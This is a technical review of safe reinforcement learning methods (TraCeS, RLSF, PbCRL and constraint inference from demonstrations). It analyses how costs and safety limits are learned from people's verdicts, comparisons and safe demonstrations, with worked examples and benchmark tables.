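TraCeS drops the assumption that a step is safe or unsafe in itself. A car may be allowed a few seconds outside its lane but not a minute, so whether one more second is acceptable depends on how long it has already been outside. Low and colleagues assume only that once a run becomes unacceptable, nothing the policy does later can make it acceptable again. This fits crashes and used-up safety budgets, but not a judge who forgives a bad start because of a good recovery.

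Let $\hat P_{0:t}$ be the estimated probability that a run has not yet violated the rule by step $t$. If violations are permanent, this can only stay the same or fall. The ratio of each value to the one before is then a factor between 0 and 1,

$$f_t=\frac{\hat P_{0:t}}{\hat P_{0:t-1}},\qquad \hat p_\tau=\prod_t f_t ,$$

where $\hat p_\tau$ is the probability that the whole run is acceptable. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, $\tilde c_t=-\log f_t$. A factor of 1 means that the step did not lower the probability at all, and its cost is 0.

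Suppose a run of three steps has factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.5. The probability that the run is acceptable is $0.99\times0.95\times0.5=0.47$. The costs are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.69, so the third step accounts for almost all of the total cost of 0.75. The probability computed from that total, $e^{-0.75}$, is also 0.47.

The network processes a run one step at a time and keeps a short summary of the run so far. It calculates each step's factor by comparing the summaries before and after that step. The policy also takes the summary as input, because staying within a cumulative limit depends on how much of it is left. Low and Kumar (2024) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, the forerunner of TraCeS, that a policy without this information could not fully comply. That version learned from labels collected beforehand, whereas TraCeS collects new ones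 as the policy changes.

TraCeS trains on the ordinary cross-entropy loss that RLSF had to abandon. The network outputs each logarithm directly, so it adds numbers instead of multiplying them, and capping each step's cost at 7 keeps the sums stable. Raising the cap to 10 made little difference on four tasks.

For the run above, the loss is 0.75 if the person accepts the run and 0.64 if they reject it. Both losses depend only on the total cost, so a single label can't show which step was unsafe. Labels on other runs help identify it. If a step also occurs often in accepted runs, training on those runs pushes its cost towards zero, and the rejections have to be explained by steps found only in rejected runs. One high-cost step is enough to explain a rejection, so the harmless steps around it can keep low costs. In RLSF, by contrast, each rejection counts against every step in the segment.

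Labels partway through a run help for the same reason, because everything before an "acceptable" verdict serves as an accepted example.

### The acceptance-rate constraint

TraCeS does not know the true cost or its threshold, so it can't limit the average cost directly. It limits the share of unacceptable runs. If $\Psi(\tau)$ is 1 for an acceptable run and 0 for any other, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\Psi(\tau)]\ \ge\ d .$$

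Low and colleagues set $d$ to 0.9, so at least nine runs in ten should be acceptable, but the constraint does not limit how bad the unacceptable ones can be.

During training, the estimate $\hat p_\tau$ takes the place of the true verdict, and the requirement becomes $\mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau]\ge d$. PPO-Lagrangian can't use this form, because it needs a sum of step costs and $\hat p_\tau$ is a product. Jensen's inequality provides a way around the problem. It implies that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

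$$\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\log\hat p_\tau]\;=\;-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big].$$

If the average total cost is at most $-\log d$, the right-hand side is at least $\log d$. The left-hand side is then at least $\log d$ too, so the policy meets the requirement. This limit on the average total cost is an ordinary CMDP constraint, and for $d = 0.9$ its threshold is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

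The new constraint is stricter than the one it replaces. If nine of ten runs have $\hat p_\tau=1$ and one has $\hat p_\tau=0.01$, the average is 0.901, which just meets the original requirement. But the bad run has a cost of 4.61, so the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the budget of 0.105. To stay within that budget, the policy could produce such a run only about 2.3% of the time.

This caution is only as reliable as the estimator's probabilities. Suppose a policy finds a new way of driving, and the estimator always gives it a 0.95 probability of being safe, although people would reject half of these runs. The average predicted cost is 0.05, well within the budget, so the policy passes. Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it favours whatever earns high reward at a low predicted cost. Low and colleagues state that the estimate must be a good substitute for the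 verdict on the runs that the current policy produces. They retrain the estimator on recent runs for this reason, but they don't prove that it stays accurate.

The proof and the practice also differ for tasks without a natural end, where Low and colleagues discount later costs. A discounted total can be within the budget when the full total is not, and the inequality does not cover that case.

### Why the gap bound is so loose

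Low and colleagues also try to show that Jensen's inequality doesn't make the constraint much too strict. They prove that

$$\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau]-\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p_\tau]\ \le\ \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_\tau)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lowest value that $\hat p_\tau$ can take. With a cap of 7 on each step's cost, $\epsilon$ is $e^{-7}$ for a run of one step, and the variance is multiplied by about 600,000. For a run of $T$ steps, $\epsilon$ is $e^{-7T}$. At 1,000 steps, the multiplier is a number with about 6,080 digits.

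The bound is then useless unless the variance is almost exactly zero, because the average total cost of a 1,000-step run, and therefore the gap, can't exceed 7,000 anyway. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose on long runs and call it a worst-case diagnostic. Its looseness doesn't make the constraint less safe, but nobody can tell from the theorem how much reward is lost to the extra caution.

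They expect the gap to shrink during training, because the estimator becomes more stable and the variance falls. But the variance also reflects real differences between runs. It is 0.09 in the example of ten runs, and a perfect estimator would give about the same value. It approaches zero only when nearly all of the policy's runs get the same verdict.

### Which runs to show to people

A policy may produce tens of thousands of runs in training, far more than anyone can label, so RLSF selects only novel runs for labelling. It converts each state into a short string of plus and minus signs, using random projections that usually give similar states the same string, and counts how often each string appears in labelled runs. A run is novel if at least a set number of its states have strings with a count of zero. As the policy converges, novel runs become rarer, so RLSF requests fewer labels without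 needing a fixed schedule.

Chirra and colleagues compared choosing novel runs with choosing runs at random and choosing those on which the network was least certain. With about 2,000 labelled runs for each method, choosing novel runs worked best. They also confirmed that the network made more mistakes on novel runs. However, a familiar state can still have an unclear cost, for instance after equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels, and choosing runs by novelty will miss such states.

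TraCeS selects runs by uncertainty instead. Its network outputs a distribution for each step's cost, which gives a run's total cost a mean and a standard deviation. TraCeS picks the runs with the highest ratio of standard deviation to mean. Suppose one run has a predicted cost of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and another has a predicted cost of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.1, so a person sees the first run. This choice is sensible because the first run has a probability of about 0.6 of being acceptable, while the second is almost certainly unacceptable.

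The ratio can also pick runs whose labels would add little information. A run with a predicted cost of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a ratio of 1, although the estimator gives it about a 99% chance of being acceptable. Nor does the spread measure how unfamiliar a run is, because a network can assign a narrow distribution to behaviour that was absent from its training data. RLSF's novelty rule would catch such behaviour.

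With 1,000 labelled runs per policy, this selection rule kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 test tasks, while random selection did so on 10. Random selection exceeded the limit on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where its cost was 31.1 compared with 18.0 for the selection rule, and on BallRun, where the costs were 30.8 and 24.3. The selection rule earned more reward on eight of the other ten tasks, though random selection sometimes had the lower cost.

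### Costs against a limit of 25

The true limit is 25 on all 12 tasks. TraCeS is not given this limit, while RLSF is given the limit but not the cost. In the table, "cost and threshold" is the baseline mentioned earlier, which estimates the two separately. It used 12,000 labelled runs on each of the Circle tasks and 6,000 on each of the others. The figures are averages over eight random seeds.

| Task | Cost: cost and threshold | Cost: RLSF | Cost: TraCeS | Labelled runs: RLSF | Labelled runs: TraCeS |
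|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 25.3 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 22.7 | 2.6 | 19.8 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 28.2 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 7,601 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 20.3 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 284.2 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 16.7 | 0.3 | 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

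TraCeS also met the limit on four tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, which RLSF's code does not support, with costs from 13.6 to 24.7. In total, it met the limit on all 12 tasks, compared with 5 for the baseline. PPO-Lagrangian, given the true cost and limit, met it on only 7, perhaps because it targets exactly the limit, while the Jensen constraint leaves a margin.

RLSF exceeded the cost limit only on CarCircle1, and on five tasks its costs were far below the limit, as would happen if it overestimated them. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight tasks, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2d RLSF had higher reward and lower cost. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RLSF, because Low and colleagues gave it the same labels as TraCeS, which record whether the total cost has passed 25. RLSF is designed for labels that record whether a segment contains any unsafe step.

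RLSF used fewer labelled runs on the two PointCircle tasks and more on the other six. These counts depend more on when each method stopped requesting labels than on how many it needed. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 3,000 labelled runs on PointCircle1, its cost was 15.5, slightly lower than before. With 1,000, its average cost still stayed within the limit on every task, though the reward on Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657. However, the average cost on PointCircle2 was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7 across seeds, so some policies must have exceeded 25.

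The counts also leave out the recorded runs that Low and colleagues used to pretrain both methods' cost models. Without this pretraining, TraCeS still stayed within the limit on all four tasks they tried, but it earned less reward.

These results are all average costs. TraCeS constrains the share of acceptable runs, but Low and colleagues don't report that share for these 12 tasks.

### One verdict or fifty

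A "labelled run" in these experiments has more than one label. On the longest tasks, the script gave a verdict every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps had 50 verdicts. Because a run stays unacceptable after a violation, a person could supply all 50 by marking only the first checkpoint after the violation. But they would have to notice when it happened, which is harder than judging the run as a whole.

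Low and colleagues also tested TraCeS with a single verdict at the end of each run, using 5,000 runs. The cost stayed within the limit on Ant (16.6) and on CarRun (6.2), where a car drives between two boundaries. It was slightly over the limit on AntRun (26.6) and well over it on HalfCheetah (50.8). With 1,000 runs and a verdict every 100 steps, Ant and HalfCheetah stayed within the limit, while Hopper and Walker2d exceeded it by a few points. So one verdict per run is sometimes enough, but the main results depend on more frequent verdicts.

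The behaviour depends on the verdicts, as it should. When the script accepted runs with a true cost of up to 50, the costs on four tasks rose to between 38.9 and 49.9. Raising the target $d$ from 0.9 to 0.99 had little effect, but lowering it to 0.5 pushed the cost above 25 on all four tasks tested, and to 49.1 on Hopper.

### Wrong labels and a human judge

Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random to imitate careless judges. The table gives the average costs with 1,000 labelled runs.

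| Task | No errors | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The TraCeS paper concludes that the method is robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the tasks with up to 10% of labels wrong. On Hopper, the policy exceeded the limit with only 5% wrong. The paper also argues that noise makes the method more cautious because it widens the gap in Jensen's inequality. The AntRun results fit this explanation up to 10% noise, since cost and reward fell together, but the Hopper results do not.

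Mistakes by real people may do more harm than random flips. If a flipped label marks a run as unacceptable at step 200 and the next label marks it as acceptable at step 220, the two contradict each other, and the many correct labels around them outweigh the error. But a person who misses a violation will get every later verdict in that run wrong, and those verdicts will be consistent with each other.

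The one test with human labels used HalfCheetah. An annotator watched 100 runs for each of three seeds and marked those in which the robot fell within 150 steps. Low and colleagues turned off the task reward, so the policy learned only from these labels. The annotator then judged ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 66.7% of runs with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF and 33.3% with the cost-and-threshold baseline.

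Those percentages are 20, 15 and 10 runs out of 30, so chance could easily account for the difference between TraCeS and RLSF. A third of TraCeS's runs still ended in a fall, so it was well short of 90%. The task was also easy to judge, and the policy had no incentive to take risks because it had no reward to pursue. The study shows that the method can learn something from a person's verdicts, but it does not test whether people can supply the subtler judgements that motivated the work, such as when a swerve is justified.

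### What the step costs mean

The step costs reproduce the verdicts but need not equal the hidden true cost. In these tasks, every unsafe step has a true cost of 1, whether it is the third in a run or the twenty-sixth. For TraCeS, the third barely lowers the probability that the run is acceptable, so a perfect estimator would give it a cost near 0. The twenty-sixth takes the run over the limit, so it would get a very high cost. Low and colleagues found this pattern in the learned costs, which peaked around the step at which the true total passed 25 and were low on steps with no true cost.

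The verdicts don't determine a unique set of costs. A factor of 0.5 on one step gives a run the same probability as factors of about 0.71 on each of two steps. If the two steps always occur together, no number of labels on complete runs can show which division is right. This ambiguity matters little until the policy learns to avoid one step and keep the other, which may be the dangerous one.

A step can also get a high cost because it often precedes accidents, even if it doesn't cause them. For example, drivers brake hard just before many collisions, so a model trained on verdicts might assign a high cost to the braking instead of the speed that made it necessary. A policy trained on that model would have a reason to brake less. New labels on the resulting runs could correct the model, but only after the policy had braked too little.

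*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) infers the cost of each step offline, from recorded runs that a monitor stopped at the first violation. After each step, a network predicts whether the run will end in a violation, and the step's cost is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predictions over three steps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the run does end in a violation. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is added to the last step, so the costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and sum to 1. Unlike in TraCeS, a cost can be negative, for example when a car moves away from danger.

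Gelo and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, however poor the predictions are. The proof works because each run's total cost stays the same, so it can't show that the cost is assigned to the right steps. It also covers undiscounted totals, while their training method discounts later costs. In tests with simulated highway traffic and a robot arm, they report about a fivefold reduction in violations. They tried five cost budgets for each method and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, a choice that a developer with only recorded runs could not make. One limitation they list is that the method identifies risky situations, but not necessarily the actions that caused them.

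## Why correct rankings can still understate danger

TraCeS limits the share of unacceptable runs, which people's verdicts measure directly. Most safe reinforcement learning methods instead limit the average cost, which depends on the size of each cost. PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), which Li and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, addresses the errors that this dependence can cause. Like Safe RLHF, it learns a cost from comparisons and safety labels, then trains a policy to keep the average learned cost at or below zero.

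Suppose the limit on mean cost is 25, and a policy produces nine runs that cost 10 and one that costs 200. The true mean is 29, so the policy breaks the limit. A cost model gets the nine low-cost runs right but estimates the worst run's cost at 60. It still ranks every run correctly and puts each one on the right side of the limit, but the estimated mean is only 15, so the policy passes.

A judge who never makes mistakes would give the same answers whether the tenth run had a total cost of 60 or 200, because either way it is unsafe and worse than the others. The answers alone therefore can't determine the average cost. The model adds up costs over steps, which narrows the possibilities somewhat, since a run with 200 violations should get a higher total than one with 60. But the judge never checks these totals.

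### Where the expensive runs come from

Li and colleagues argue that costs in safe reinforcement learning are mostly heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest. They attribute this to chains of accidents. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position, so one collision leads to others.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured such tails in Safety Gymnasium by running each trained policy 100 times and averaging the cost of the ten worst runs. For a standard multiplier method, that average was 5.4 to 9.5 times the overall mean on four navigation tasks, but only 1.4 to 4.3 times on four tasks where a robot runs or walks. On a task where a robot pushes a box, another method had a mean cost of 20, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 204. Nearly all of the cost came from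 those runs, because costs can't be negative and the worst tenth can therefore average at most ten times the mean, apart from rounding.

In the navigation runs with the most violations, the violations built up over long stretches. A chain of accidents could explain this, but so could a robot stuck in a hazardous area. The layout also changed from run to run, so some runs may have been harder.

### Why the standard loss pulls the tail in

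If the safety threshold is a learned cost of 0, as in Safe RLHF, the standard loss on an "unsafe" label is $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$, where $\hat C$ is the run's learned cost. The gradient pushes $\hat C$ up with a strength of $\sigma(-\hat C)$, which falls from 0.5 at $\hat C = 0$ to 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Once $\hat C$ is a few points above 0, the label therefore has almost no further effect, whether the run's true cost is 26 or 200. Comparisons also lose their effect once the worse run's learned cost is a few points above the other run's.

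The loss on a "safe" label is the mirror image, so training tends to place safe and unsafe runs about equally far from zero. But with a limit of 25, a run's true cost can be at most 25 below the limit, while it can be hundreds above it. Suppose the learned costs in the ten-run example are -3 for each safe run and 3 for the unsafe one. Their mean is -2.4, so the policy passes. Measured from the limit, the true costs are -15 and 175, with a mean of 4, so the policy actually exceeds the limit on average.

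### The dead zone

PbCRL changes the loss on "unsafe" labels to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big),\qquad \delta>0 .$$

The model now has to give unsafe runs a learned cost above $\delta$, not just above 0. Li and colleagues call the interval from 0 to $\delta$ the dead zone. If an unsafe run has a learned cost of 2, the loss pushes that cost up with a strength of $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27, when $\delta=1$, compared with $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, without the dead zone.

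Li and colleagues prove three results about this loss. In the lemma, they show that it pushes up the learned cost of an unsafe run more strongly than the standard loss does, at every value of that cost, because the sigmoid is an increasing function.

The theorem extends the lemma to many training steps. Suppose two estimates of the same unsafe run's cost start equal, and one is trained with each loss. After the first step, the dead-zone estimate is higher because its loss pushed it up more. At any reasonable learning rate, another step with the same loss for both would keep them in the same order, and the dead-zone loss's stronger push raises its estimate further. By induction, the dead-zone estimate stays higher throughout training.

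The corollary concerns the distribution of costs across all runs. If every unsafe run has a higher learned cost, more runs should exceed any positive cost $z$, which gives the distribution a heavier right tail. Strictly, the share of runs above $z$ rises only if some run's cost crosses $z$. If one run in ten is unsafe and its cost rises from 3 to 3.5, the share above 3.2 rises from 0 to 10%, but the share above 2 stays at 10%.

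These results compare the dead-zone loss with the standard loss, so they don't show that the new tail is correct. The theorem also covers each run's label by itself, without the comparisons or the effect of other runs on the same network.

The argument behind the theorem also limits how much the dead zone can help. The dead-zone estimate minus $\delta$ follows the standard update exactly, but from a starting point $\delta$ lower. It stays below the standard estimate, so the dead zone raises an unsafe run's estimated cost by less than $\delta$. In the ten-run example, a margin of 1 would raise the worst run from 3 to less than 4, and the mean would still be below -2.3. The policy would fail only with a margin above 24. The new label loss also does not distinguish a run that cost 26 from one that cost 200, so it shifts the unsafe runs up together and does little to stretch the tail.

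A large margin can instead overstate danger. If half the judges call a run unsafe, the standard loss gives it a cost of 0, while the dead-zone loss gives it $\delta/2$. With $\delta=1$, a run has a cost of 0 when about 41% of judges call it unsafe, so the dead zone also makes the threshold stricter. If $\delta$ is too large, a policy that meets the true limit can violate the learned one, and training will give up reward for unnecessary caution.

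### The signal-to-noise term and the two training stages

PbCRL adds a third term to the comparison and label losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SNR}}=-\,\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat C)}{H},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(\hat C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, $H$ is the entropy of the comparison answers, and $\zeta$ sets the term's weight. The term rewards the model for spreading out its costs. If every run had nearly the same cost, the policy would get little guidance on what to change. Li and colleagues show that more variance raises an upper bound on the size of the policy's cost gradient. However, a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient, or one that points in the right direction.

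The entropy is meant to measure noise in the answers, but it can't distinguish a perfect judge from someone who guesses if the two runs in each pair are in random order. Both will choose the first run about half the time, so the entropy is $\ln 2$ in both cases. The loss also has no minimum, because the model can keep lowering it by spreading the costs further. A small weight and early stopping limit this spreading.

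Training has two stages. In the first, the cost model learns from 18,000 queries about recorded runs, with $\delta$ fixed. In the second, PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on the learned cost, while another 2,000 queries about the policy's own runs refine the cost model.

During the second stage, Li and colleagues also adjust $\delta$ so that the share of runs with a learned cost above zero matches the share labelled unsafe. If judges call 30% of runs unsafe but the model puts only 20% above zero, the model is underestimating the risk. This check would miss the error in the ten-run example, because the model that shrank the worst run's cost to 60 still put the correct share of runs, one in ten, above zero.

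Li and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the whole procedure converges to a locally optimal policy. This policy is the best among similar policies under the learned constraint, so the proof does not show that it satisfies the true constraint.

### Six robot tasks

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six Safety Gymnasium tasks. They gave each learning method 20,000 queries, which a script answered using the true cost. At the speed of the annotators in the car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues, people would need about 44 hours to compare 20,000 pairs of short clips, and longer to compare whole runs of 1,000 steps. The recorded runs for PbCRL's first stage came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which needs a cost function to train, so a developer without a cost function would have to find other recordings.

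The table gives average costs over five random seeds, with rewards in brackets. "Standard loss" is a version of Safe RLHF adapted to control tasks, and "true cost" is PPO-Lagrangian with the real cost and limit. RLSF is also given the limit.

| Task | Limit | True cost | PbCRL | Standard loss | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 (2,619) | 4.66 (2,367) | 5.58 (2,494) | 3.26 (2,084) |
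| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 (3,057) | 4.62 (2,659) | 4.91 (2,807) | 3.66 (2,415) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 (5,876) | 4.85 (5,247) | 5.89 (5,948) | 4.05 (4,816) |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 (23.50) | 18.50 (23.41) | 26.97 (24.26) | 8.20 (5.78) |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 (4.77) | 34.86 (3.20) | 41.85 (4.09) | 20.05 (1.07) |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 (8.96) | 37.51 (8.73) | 50.78 (9.01) | 4.26 (-2.01) |

PbCRL met the limit on all six tasks. The standard loss met it only on Walker2d, where it also earned more reward than PbCRL. The standard loss exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% on the three navigation tasks and by at most 18% on the others. This fits Tetteh and Fleming's finding that tails are longer in navigation. RLSF was safe but too cautious, and on Button its reward was negative.

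PbCRL's safety margin was sometimes small. On Push, its average cost was 0.14 below the limit of 35, with a standard deviation of 3.13 across seeds, so some of its policies probably exceeded the limit. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 on every task, PbCRL slightly exceeded it on HalfCheetah (20.25) and Push (20.66), while the standard loss exceeded the limit on all six tasks.

The accuracy figures support the claim that correct judgements are not enough to make a policy safe. On Button, the standard cost model was 82% accurate and PbCRL's was 80%, yet the standard model led to a much more dangerous policy. But both models made mistakes, so the size of the costs may not explain the whole difference.

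### What each part contributed

Changing the margin had a large effect on cost. The other parts of PbCRL stayed the same in these tests.

| Margin $\delta$ | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Push: cost (limit 35) | Push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

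A margin of 1 was enough to bring the average cost within the limit, although it would not have been enough in the ten-run example. This may be because a policy near the limit produces many runs with learned costs close to zero, where a small shift matters most. A margin of 2 made the policies more cautious than necessary. Li and colleagues knew the true costs, so they could see that 1 worked best. They also tried giving the standard model a lower limit, which made it safer but sacrificed more reward than PbCRL did. A developer who doesn't know the true limit couldn't lower it by a chosen amount.

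The signal-to-noise term mainly improved reward. Removing it left the final cost on Goal almost unchanged, at 18.4, but lowered the reward from 23.4 to 20.7. Making the term ten times stronger cut the reward to 6.5 and raised the cost to 21.9. The second training stage was necessary to meet the limits. With only the first stage, the cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push.

To test whether the dead zone restores the tail, Li and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which is smaller when the two are more alike. On Goal, it was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard loss. But on a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0, so a better match to the true distribution can't explain why PbCRL stayed within the limit there and the standard loss did not.

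PbCRL assumes that feedback is free of noise, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. When they randomly flipped 10% of the comparison answers, PbCRL's distance on Goal rose to 36.8, still below the 60.1 for the standard loss. With 30% flipped, PbCRL did slightly worse than the standard loss, at 82.8 against 79.6. They report only these distances, so the test doesn't show whether policies trained on noisy answers would be safe.

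The one experiment with human judgements used the Safe RLHF data to train a small language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged PbCRL's responses more harmless than the starting model's 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF's. Helpfulness was about equal. A single response has no chain of collisions, so the improvement must have another cause, perhaps the stricter threshold.

### Average cost or acceptance rate

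The ten-run example also shows that two common definitions of safety can conflict. Nine of the ten runs have costs below 25, so the policy meets the acceptance rate of 0.9 that Low and colleagues require. But its mean cost is 29, which exceeds the limit in a CMDP. Peng and colleagues found the opposite conflict, safety compensation, in language models, where the average cost is within the limit although many responses are unsafe.

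Whether to use the average cost or the acceptance rate depends on what the cost measures. If a run that costs 200 does far more harm than one that costs 26, the acceptance rate doesn't reflect that difference. The average is less suitable if any run over the limit is equally unacceptable, because it can stay within the limit even when too many runs exceed it.

Li, Ruan and Geng, who later created PbCRL, argued for the second view in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They required $\Pr(C\le d)\ge 1-\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a run's total cost, $d$ is the limit and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed share of violations. They considered a limit on average cost unsuitable for safety-critical uses because it does not strictly limit how often runs exceed $d$. PbCRL nevertheless limits the average, and its results don't include the share of runs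 within the limit.

With a suitable cost function, limiting the average total cost also limits the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a cost for policies that should avoid unsafe states altogether. If the allowed probability of a violation is $p$ and a run has $H$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1-p/H$ and each safe one costs $-p/H$. Without discounting, a run's total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus $p$. If the average total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $p$, and so is the probability of having any.

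A policy can keep the probability of an accident below $p$ and still average more than $p$ unsafe steps per run, especially when one accident leads to others. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and 5% of runs contain an accident that leads to ten unsafe steps. The policy meets the probability limit, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, five times what the average constraint allows.

One could instead limit the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, which is 200 in the ten-run example. Yang, Simão and colleagues warn in *WCSAC* that constraining expected cost without considering the tail can be hazardous. A policy whose worst tenth of runs averages at most 25 also meets a mean limit of 25 and an acceptance rate of 0.9. But this limit may be too strict for some tasks. None of the methods in Tetteh and Fleming's main comparison met it on any of four navigation tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened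 the constraints on a simpler task, the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within the limit.

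## Inferring what is forbidden from safe demonstrations alone

The methods so far learn from feedback that covers some unsafe behaviour, so that behaviour had to occur first. When failures are too dangerous or too rare to collect, a developer may have only recordings of an expert doing the task safely. These recordings contain no "unsafe" labels, but they can still reveal a rule if the expert gave something up to follow it. For example, if a driver in a hurry makes a long detour around an open field, the field probably contains something a car should avoid.

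*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It assumes that the developer knows how the robot can move and what the expert was trying to minimise, such as path length. If the expert took the safe path with the lowest value of that quantity, every path with a lower value that the robot could have followed must break some rule. The algorithm generates such paths and uses them as unsafe examples.

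### A grid worked by hand

A robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid with rows A, B and C and columns 1 to 4. An expert who wants to get it from B1 to B4 in as few moves as safely possible takes it up to row A, along it and back down, which takes five moves. The only shorter path runs straight along row B and takes three. The expert didn't use it, so B2, B3 or both must be unsafe.

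Each of the 12 cells could be safe or unsafe, so there are 4,096 possible unsafe sets at the start. The demonstration shows that six cells are safe, which leaves 64 sets. The generated path rules out the quarter of these in which B2 and B3 are both safe, leaving 48. In a second demonstration, the expert goes from A3 straight down to C3. This shows that B3 is safe, so B2 must be unsafe.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
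|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| B | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| C | undecided | undecided | safe | undecided |

Eight sets still fit the data, because C1, C2 and C4 could each be safe or unsafe. B2 is in all eight, so it must be unsafe.

On larger grids, an integer program does this bookkeeping. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The program looks for values that satisfy

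$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{cheaper path}}O(z)\ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every generated path. To test whether a cell is certainly unsafe, the algorithm sets it to 0 and checks whether any solution remains. If B2 were 0, the straight path would have no unsafe cell, so there is no solution. Nothing can prove in the same way that an unvisited cell is safe, because marking every unvisited cell unsafe always fits the data.

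Chou and colleagues counted the remaining sets on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where the robot could also move diagonally.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets that fit the demonstrations | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Sets that also fit the generated paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert had left eight cells unvisited, which allowed $2^8 = 256$ possible sets of unsafe cells. The generated paths cut these to 3. Six of the cells are certainly unsafe. At least one of the other two is unsafe, but no further demonstration could show which, because no lower-cost path for any task passes through only one of them.

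For continuous movements, the algorithm cannot list every path that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective, so it samples some. It repeatedly changes a path in a random direction by a random amount, keeping each new path physically possible and better-scoring than the demonstration. Where it can, it changes only a short stretch, so that few states could be the reason the new path is forbidden.

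### What the certainty depends on

"Certainly unsafe" means certain only if the algorithm has the right objective for the driver and the right model of the car. If the driver took the detour for the view and the objective leaves that out, the algorithm will forbid a harmless field. It will also infer a rule that doesn't exist if the car couldn't turn sharply enough to enter the field but the steering model allows the turn.

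The expert doesn't have to be perfect, but the developer needs a limit on how far the expert's cost can exceed the minimum. If a demonstration's cost may be up to $1+\delta$ times that of the best safe path, only paths whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are sure to be unsafe. In the hand-worked grid, if the expert may be 50% over the minimum, the cut-off is $5/1.5=3.33$, so the three-move path still counts as unsafe. If the expert may be 100% over, the cut-off is 2.5, and the detour no longer shows that any path is unsafe.

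When the demonstrations came from people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues gave each lower-cost path a probability of being unsafe. The probability was 1 for a path at less than 90% of the demonstration's cost and 0.5 for one at 95%. The resulting map of unsafe areas was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

Even with a perfect expert, only the outer layer of a forbidden region can be identified as unsafe with certainty. The algorithm can single out one state on a path as unsafe only if all the others are known to be safe, so the unsafe state must be within one step of safe ones. If the whole layer were known, uncertainty about the interior would matter little, since a robot can't get inside without crossing the layer. But often only part of the layer is known. For example, when the objective is path length, the method learns little along an obstacle's long straight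 edges, because no shortcut there touches just one of the obstacle's states.

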